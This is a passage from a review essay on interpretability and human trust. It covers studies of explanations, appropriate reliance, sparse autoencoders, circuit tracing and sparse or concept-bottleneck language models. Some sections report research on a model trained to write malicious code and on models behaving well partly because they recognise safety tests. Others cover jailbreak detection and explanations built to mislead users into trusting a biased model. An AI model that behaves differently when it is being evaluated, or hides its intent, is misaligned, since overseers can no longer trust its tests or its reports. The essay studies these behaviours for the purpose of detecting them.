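| Zhu and colleagues | Judging how well a controller will drive elsewhere | A directly trained simple model, compared with an unexplained network |
| Narayan | Predicting a path | Post-hoc explanation by demonstration |

None of these studies compares people given a network and a post-hoc explanation with people given a simple model that does the driving itself. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but their networks came with no explanation, and the two kinds of controller drove differently. The studies also don't compare a distilled tree with one trained directly.

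A fair comparison would have to score people's predictions against whatever controls the car. Suppose participants work out a decision tree's action correctly 90% of the time. If the tree controls the car, they predict the car's action correctly 90% of the time. If a network controls the car and the tree is only an explanation that matches it in 90% of cases, they predict the car's action correctly about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, assuming the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out). Scoring the answers against the tree would give 90% in both cases. Observers who know the task might do better than 81% by noticing when the explanation looks wrong.

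Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that people tend to understand and trust explanations that match their expectations, so designers who rely on user ratings may favour explanations that suit the audience over ones that describe the model. Herman proposes building the most faithful explanation first, then simplifying it for readers as a separate step, for example by cutting a tree from 40 levels to 10, so that researchers can measure what the simplification loses.

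To test whether people can detect faults, researchers would have to plant an error, such as a wrong input name in one line of a controller, and count how many people find it without a hint. Kenny and colleagues' online follow-up on their driving planner came close to this, but it used only situations where the explanations had already proved useful.

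## Studies of trust and reliance among operators and users

A supervisor who understands a controller's rules still has to decide when to step in. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, yet many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the system afterwards and treat a higher rating as a success.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot. People overtrust a robot if they expect more of it than it can do, and undertrust it if they expect less. Supervisors who do either make mistakes, so a better measure is appropriate reliance, following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

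### How more trust can produce worse results

Suppose a delivery robot asks its supervisor to approve 100 decisions about whether to cross a busy corridor or wait. The robot makes the right choice 80 times. If the supervisor overrules it, the robot does the opposite. The robot's designers then add an explanation to each request, and the supervisor's behaviour changes:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
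|---|---|---|
| Right choices that the supervisor approves | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong choices that the supervisor overrules | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Total approvals | 78 | 89 |
| Right outcomes | 82 | 79 |

The supervisor now approves more of the robot's choices and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But together they get fewer right outcomes than before, and fewer than the 80 the robot would have achieved alone.

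If *p* is the share of choices the system gets right, *a* the share of right choices the supervisor approves, and *b* the share of wrong choices the supervisor overrules, then:

share of right outcomes = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

When *p* is 0.99, a supervisor who approves everything scores 99%, although *b* is zero and the supervisor is useless. Researchers therefore learn more by reporting *a* and *b* separately. They also have to consider how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly approving a crossing is ten times as harmful as needlessly reversing a right choice, the explanations in the example raise the total harm from 90 units to 156.

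### Leaving out what a user would object to

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether someone could deliberately use explanations to create misplaced trust. They asked 47 law students which factors a model should use to help judges make bail decisions. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use prior jail terms and failures to appear in court.

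Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted. They wrote it as a list of rules so that they could show it to people, and they also generated three explanations of it, each a list of rules with high fidelity. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

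| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of those four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with the two wanted inputs, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's outputs because other inputs, such as where a person lives, correlate strongly with race. ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have made the reverse mistake by including race. The researchers warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning did not prevent the effect.

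Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss as chance. The experiment comes close to a direct comparison between reading the model that acts and reading a post-hoc explanation, and nearly all the students who read the model rejected it. However, Lakkaraju and Bastani instructed their program to leave out race and gender. An ordinary explanation program might do so by accident when inputs are correlated, but the experiment doesn't show how often. The students also had to recognise the objectionable inputs by name, which they could not have done with unlabelled inputs like those of the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

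Six other students could question the explanation program, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Letting people ask their own questions may protect them against a selective explanation, though six people are too few to be sure.

### Advice that people accept whether or not it is right

Honest explanations can also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better in those studies than people with its help. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will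 raise their score, even if they become worse at spotting its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question. For the reviews, the researchers set the accuracy needed for a bonus above the AI's own, so participants could not earn it by accepting every recommendation.

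On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

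The book reviews were an exception, as highlighting the words behind the recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

They also tried showing people arguments for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Human-written explanations for the reviews did no better than automatic ones, so poor automatic explanations can't be the whole problem.

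Later findings are mostly similar. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually about 76% accurate, so many participants probably relied on it too little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow the AI more, mostly when it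 was wrong. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency on 240 people who were judging used-car prices. The AI based its advice on separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, and some participants were shown both assessments. Seeing them separately made people follow the advice more often when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time in both cases. A supervisor who sees that a robot's camera and radar agree could similarly rely on the robot too much if both sensors tend to fail in the same conditions.

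Written explanations improved accuracy in the used-car experiment, but Mishra and colleagues found no improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. When advice is right three times out of four, people who accept more of it will score higher on average.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Highlighting words in a review doesn't help much with checking, because a reader still has to read the rest to know whether those words are representative. A robot's planned path, drawn on a map of the building, is easier to check because a supervisor can see at a glance whether it goes through a wall.

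### Watching a robot's real decision tree

In the experiments on advice, people answered separate questions and made each final decision, whereas an autonomous system keeps acting while its supervisor reads. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. In their experiment, set in the game Minecraft, a person built a house with materials that a simulated robot collected and crafted.

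The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as two small decision trees, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action. Participants saw either no explanation, a short phrase stating the robot's current decision, or the trees with the active branch highlighted. The trees were the policy the robot ran rather than a post-hoc explanation of it.

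In the first experiment, 48 people watched the robot work and answered questions whenever the game paused. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In a second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. The 13 slower players, whom Paleja and colleagues call novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but they did not finish sooner with the trees. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one that chose the robot's actions. Paleja and colleagues suspect that these players already knew roughly what the robot would do, so reading about it only slowed them down.

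Participants rated the robot that displayed its trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing, although both had the same policy. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the trees, even though they helped neither group build faster.

The groups were small, and the researchers divided players into novices and experts only after seeing how fast they built alone. Everyone had played the game for at least 20 hours, so even the novices knew the controls. The researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, and they measured building time, not whether people noticed errors. The trees might help an inspector looking for a rare fault more than they help a player trying to build quickly.

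### Explaining only what the person asked

One way to give people less to read is to answer a narrower question. People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another, and the answer is called a contrastive explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that generates these explanations for agents whose designers write their behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The program looks up the reasons for an action in the agent's own tree of goals and plans, then removes those that apply equally to the alternative.

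For example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to use the office kitchen. A full explanation of this action has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- its own card was available
- a staff card was available
- its colleague Ann was not in her office, where it could also have got coffee
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop
- it preferred using its own card to borrowing one

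If someone asks why the system did not borrow a colleague's card, only two parts of the explanation remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

Winikoff tested the explanations in an online survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Among people who read contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. Among those who read full explanations, the medians were between 3.0 and 3.2. Among those who read no explanation, they were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group. In two of the six scenarios, people who read no explanation were also more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read full explanations.

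Full explanations can reduce trust in a system that is working properly. Contrastive explanations avoided this, but they didn't produce significantly more trust than giving no explanation. Contrastive explanations can also answer the wrong question. One explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. The survey measured attitudes towards systems that behaved sensibly, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation would help people reject a bad action.

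Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, varied the amount of information people received while they steered a robotic arm with a joystick. The arm's software guesses which object the person wants and mixes the person's command with its own:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × software's command

The software's influence over the arm, α, rises with its confidence in its guess about which object the person wants, so a confident wrong guess pulls the arm away from that object. Belsare and colleagues tested several ways of telling users about these guesses. Some versions gave only the best guess, by drawing a box around the object or naming it aloud. Others gave the probabilities the software assigned to the possible objects, either through boxes with percentages on a screen or through speech. Twenty-five people tried every version, as well as one without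 feedback, on two tasks.

With any form of feedback, the software's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often. Showing the probabilities brought no significant further improvement. A user who sees a box around the wrong bottle can correct the arm at once with the joystick, without knowing that the software assigns the right bottle a 40% probability.

The displays' effect on trust depended on the task. When people sorted recycling on a cluttered table, the single box raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, but none of the other displays produced a significant increase. When people put groceries on shelves, no display increased trust significantly. For the shelves, 52% of people preferred the boxes with percentages, compared with only 16% for the recycling. One participant said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or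 the numbers."

Belsare and colleagues recruited their participants on a university campus and plan to test people with motor impairments, who are among the intended users of such arms. The result may not apply to someone investigating an accident, who might need the probabilities to work out why the arm picked up the wrong object.

### Air traffic controllers and two software agents

Professional operators judge a system against their own way of doing the job. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this in Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project is developing agents that propose clearances, which are instructions to change an aircraft's height or heading. Air traffic controllers thought aloud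 as they watched two of these agents manage simulated traffic.

Hawk, the first agent, follows rules and doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. Falcon, the second, uses optimisation to plan routes for many aircraft together. With either agent, the controllers could select an aircraft to see which others the agent treated as limiting where that aircraft could safely and efficiently go. The display also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

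The display helped controllers diagnose Hawk's mistakes. Hawk treated one pair of aircraft as a risk because the faster one was catching up with the slower one, but it was only 12 knots faster. At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

They generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, but were baffled when it kept giving headings to an aircraft that they thought a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored", they said. Hawk's simple rules did not help them because the display showed relevant aircraft and past clearances, but not the rule behind each decision. An engineer with access to the rules might have been able to find the reason.

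The controllers valued seeing what Falcon planned to do, but one of them called its complete plans "a lot to interpret", because the plan for one aircraft involved the plans for many others.

The controllers needed to see how the agents made decisions in order to trust them, but this was not enough. The controllers also expected the agents to meet professional standards and often judged that they fell short. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust.

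This loss of trust may have been appropriate. If Hawk was giving unnecessary instructions, the display worked as intended by letting the controllers see that. But controllers might also reject an efficient plan just because no human colleague would have chosen it, and the study had no independent measure of which clearances were good.

Procter and colleagues present their findings as preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part. Thinking aloud may also have made the controllers examine each decision more closely than they would during a busy shift. They watched simulated traffic and did not have to accept or reject clearances while responsible for real aircraft, so the study describes their trust but not their reliance. Measuring reliance would require giving controllers a mix of clearances known to be good or bad and counting how many of each they accept.

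## Laboratory studies of large language models: analysing a dense network or training a sparse one

Many software agents now choose their actions with a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If someone tells such an agent to free up space on a server, it writes a command, reads the result and repeats this until the task is done.

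No decision tree small enough to read can do this work. The mountain-car tree tests velocity, which means the same thing in every state, but an agent's input is a text of thousands of tokens, and a test such as "does the word *delete* appear?" reveals little about what the user wants. A person can't work through the network by hand either. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so at ten seconds per multiplication, one token would take a person about 2,500 years.

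Designers therefore can't replace the whole model with a simple one. They can either train an ordinary network and analyse its internal representation afterwards, or restrict the training so that people can read part of the computation.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought. Anyone can read this text, but it may not be faithful, like the sentences that driving models write about their paths. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that ordinary training does not make the text match the computation behind the answer, so a model can write a plausible argument and reach its answer some other way. The text can still affect the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But a supervisor can't tell from the text alone which parts the action depended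 on.

### How one neuron can serve several concepts

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

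Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they store three concepts as follows:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern, adding the products and setting any negative total to zero. If the text is only about file deletion, the totals for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the layer changes the two negative ones to zero. If the text is about file deletion and in French, the two patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the layer measures each of those concepts as 0.5 instead of 1.

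The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts. But the value of a single neuron may not identify the concept, since −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean French or sport.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that researchers train to undo superposition in a finished model. It has many more units, called features, than the layer it reads, and its training penalises it for using more than a few of them at once. With *x* for the model's activations, it computes:

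- features: *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
- reconstruction: *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂
- error: *e* = *x* − *x̂*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In a common version, training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise ‖*e*‖² + λΣ*fᵢ*, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations closely while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

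An autoencoder whose features match the three patterns in the table would describe a text about file deletion perfectly. For the French text about file deletion, it would find both concepts at half strength, and its reconstruction would be half of *x*, with the other half left in *e*. The model's later layers still use all of *x*, including the part that no feature describes.

A transcoder has a similar structure but describes a step of the model's computation. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately. A transcoder takes the input of one of these blocks and predicts the block's output using a few active features, so it can replace the block.

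### Linking the features into a graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how an 18-layer language model arrived at particular outputs. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder, in which the features at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

*ŷ*ₗ = Σ *W*ₖ→ₗ *f*ₖ, summed over all layers *k* up to *l*

To explain one output, the method holds the attention patterns at the values they had for that prompt, along with the factors that rescale the activations. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, so it equals the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight:

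input to feature *t* = Σ (activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*) + contributions from errors

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features that matter, and its edges are their effects on one another. *circuit-tracer*, a program for building these graphs, also includes nodes for the input tokens and the scores of possible output tokens, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

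Suppose an agent is about to delete a file, and the feature for "delete" receives a total input of 6. The graph might attribute 3 to a feature for "the user needs space", 1 to a feature for "temporary folder" and 2 to error nodes. A supervisor would learn two reasons for the command, but the input from the error nodes, a third of the total, would have no description.

The error nodes make the graph add up to the original model's output on that prompt, whatever the quality of the transcoder. Without them, according to the reading notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest cross-layer transcoder picked the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. If matches were independent from token to token, it would reproduce a run of ten about once in a thousand attempts. The original model therefore still has to run, and the graph is a post-hoc explanation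 of it.

The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, it can't fully explain why the model moved that information rather than something else. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They add that the connections between features are too noisy to read across all prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each one. Gao and colleagues work on a rival approach at OpenAI, but Anthropic is also cautious. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. An investigator could use such a graph to study one deletion, but not to predict when the agent will next delete something.

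### A practical test of the features

Features can look meaningful without being useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training.

Smith and colleagues built detectors that use the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. One was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The others used one or more features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected a detector with only a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

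The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new kinds of jailbreak. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking to put a harmful sentence in capital letters.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
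| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| One feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it read the reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original activations *x*. Some information about harmful intent must therefore have been in the error term. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept.

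The features did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in their formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. The team removed these differences, which also benefited the linear probe, so the comparison may understate what the autoencoder contributed. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the differences by simpler means given more time.

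After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool. Both positions are reasonable, because a tool can be poor at detecting a known danger and still help researchers explore a model when they don't know what to look for.

The linear probe is useful to a supervisor even though it explains nothing. Madsen and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. That is enough to raise an alarm about a user's request, but it would not explain why the agent complied. Madsen and colleagues also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders with different random starting points produced different sets of features for the same model. This resembles the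 Rashomon problem, except that the model stays the same and only the features used to describe it change.

### Reading the words a model is ready to produce

Anthropic has since developed a different way to read a finished model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for patterns of activation that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by computing a matrix for each layer *l*:

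*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, token *t*)

Here *h* is the list of activations that each layer passes to the next. The matrix records how much each number at the final layer changes when a number at layer *l* changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts and over the present and all later tokens, so it reflects the model's general tendencies and not the use of a word in one context. To read a layer, they apply the matrix to its activations and then use the model's own output step:

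lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Norm rescales the final activations, the matrix *W* turns them into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The researcher sees a list of tokens, with the most likely first.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" at the appropriate moments, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed the corresponding patterns from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not before. Its good behaviour in those tests may therefore have depended partly on signs that it was being tested.

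These experiments go further than a probe because the researchers changed the patterns and observed the effects. When they suppressed the patterns entirely, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also uses the pattern for "France" for several purposes, such as recalling the country's capital, currency or continent. The lens therefore seems to reveal some of the representations that matter most when an agent plans.

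Most of the model's representation still lies outside these patterns. The lists are largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and the basic lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. Finding "trick" on the list is a reason to investigate, but its absence doesn't rule out deception. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they examined the model that wrote malicious code.

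### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent superposition during training. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

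To find out whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the job, while holding all the others at their average values. A node is a neuron or a similar unit, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search accepted a circuit if its average loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

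The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on them.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines whether the closing mark is double or single. A person can follow this computation about as easily as a small decision tree.

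### A flaw that the circuit revealed

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The model's circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough.

After studying this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. Two among 20 tokens give 0.1, and the model closes only one. The full model did fail on long lists, and also when an earlier comment in the code contained an unmatched opening bracket. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, although nobody had analysed those models' circuits.

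As with the Pong program that watched the wrong paddle, a readable mechanism told researchers which test to run. The language models are tiny, though, and the amount of surrounding wiring grew quickly with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Main components | Edges linking them to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Match the quotation mark | 4 | 41 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or text | 7 | 100 |
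| Count nested brackets | 6 | 283 |

The bracket task also involved 59 lesser components with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so people could in principle explain a large part of such a network weight by weight.

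### What sparsity costs

If the total size of the model stays fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. But if researchers enlarge the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, both the circuits and the predictions improve. Designers can therefore recover some of the lost performance by enlarging the network, but they can't do this with a decision tree limited to eight leaves.

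Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They have not managed to build models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way.

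### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Since a sparse model is unlikely to replace a capable agent, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model next to an existing dense one and connected the two at every step with a "bridge", which translates activations in both directions. Let *dᵢ* and *sᵢ* be the dense and sparse activations at step *i*, *f* the translation from dense to sparse, and *g* the translation back. The training minimises the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss plus:

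Σ [ error(*f*(*dᵢ*), *sᵢ*) + error(*g*(*sᵢ*), *dᵢ*) ] + Σ [ KL(*y*, *y*ᵢ dense→sparse) + KL(*y*, *y*ᵢ sparse→dense) ]

The first sum makes the translations accurate. In the second, *y* is the dense model's output, and KL measures how far another set of predicted probabilities departs from it. "Dense→sparse" means the dense model runs the steps before *i* and the sparse model runs the rest. Training on these hybrids pushes the two models to do corresponding things at each step, which is a stronger requirement than matching outputs.

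The team tested this on the quotation marks. They changed the signal from "double" to "single" in the sparse model, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the team picked the signals by hand, so the results show that the method can work but not how much of a dense model it could explain.

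The dense model still produces the outputs in this arrangement, so the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation even though it is readable. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the computation required by building bridges only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

### Routing the output through named concepts

A concept bottleneck leaves most of the network unchanged and adds a layer of ratings for a list of named concepts just before the output, as in Kenny and colleagues' driving planner. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strict bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the list doesn't cover.

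Researchers have mostly tried building interpretability in from the start on very small language models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs with 5 to 10 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They trained it on text that another model had labelled with more than 33,000 concepts.

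Just before the output, Steerling splits its activations *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of patterns for the named concepts. The second, *u*, is a weighted sum of patterns for a much larger number of concepts that the model learned without names, and *ε* is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible next token is also a sum of three contributions, one from each part. The contribution from *k* can be divided further into one contribution per named concept.

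This sum is exact because *ε* is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*. The error nodes of an attribution graph make its sum exact in the same way, but an exact sum doesn't show that the labels are right in either case. To discourage the model from relying on the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly leave out *ε* during training. They report that the concepts contribute 87.6% of the output scores on average, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 6 units to a score, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 1, the reported share would be 90%, but only 60% of the score would come from concepts a person could read.

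The layer also lets people change the model's behaviour without retraining it. To suppress a concept, a user subtracts its contribution from the token scores. Subtracting the full contribution also raised the scores of tokens that the concept had lowered, so suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues now subtract only positive contributions.

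### Concepts that carry more than their names

Even the named part may mislead because of concept leakage. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, so a concept's rating can come to carry other information that helps with prediction. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the rating for "sports" might also encode a person's gender. The contribution of "sports" to the output would be calculated correctly, but a reader would not know that gender had affected it.

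To limit leakage, the researchers replace the model's ratings with the true labels, always at first and less often later in training. The true labels contain no hidden information, so the output layer can't learn to depend on it while they are in use. The model's own ratings are phased in because the finished model has to work with them, so some pressure to leak remains. A separate penalty keeps the named and unnamed parts from being linearly correlated, but it doesn't stop a single named concept from carrying a second meaning. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests for that directly.

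Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people, who saw words characteristic of a concept and rated how well various names fitted them, from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately similar wrong names 2.72 or less. The automatic names are therefore sensible descriptions of the words, but the experiment did not test whether they help a supervisor predict what the model will write.

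### How Steerling compares with ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's score on standard benchmarks comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Weight-sparse models fall much further short of ordinary performance for the same computation. But the comparison with open models doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because those models also differ in their training data and design. The concept layer also makes much less of the model readable than weight sparsity does, because everything below it is an ordinary dense network. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

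They measure the penalty for interpretability more directly by training smaller models of several sizes with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the penalty is small and doesn't grow with scale. The layer's share of the parameters shrinks from about 89% in the smallest of these models to 4% in Steerling.

The conclusion about performance is less certain. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computation, the models with concepts would predict text better than those without, reaching a loss of 1.19 instead of 1.86 for one type of network. It would be surprising if a restriction helped that much. Madsen and colleagues think the oversized concept layer holds back their smallest models, which makes the larger ones appear to improve faster than they do. The uncertainty ranges for the two losses also overlap. The small models are reasonable evidence that the restriction worsens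 performance only modestly, but not that the effect stays the same at sizes nobody has trained.

### Does compressing a model make it readable?

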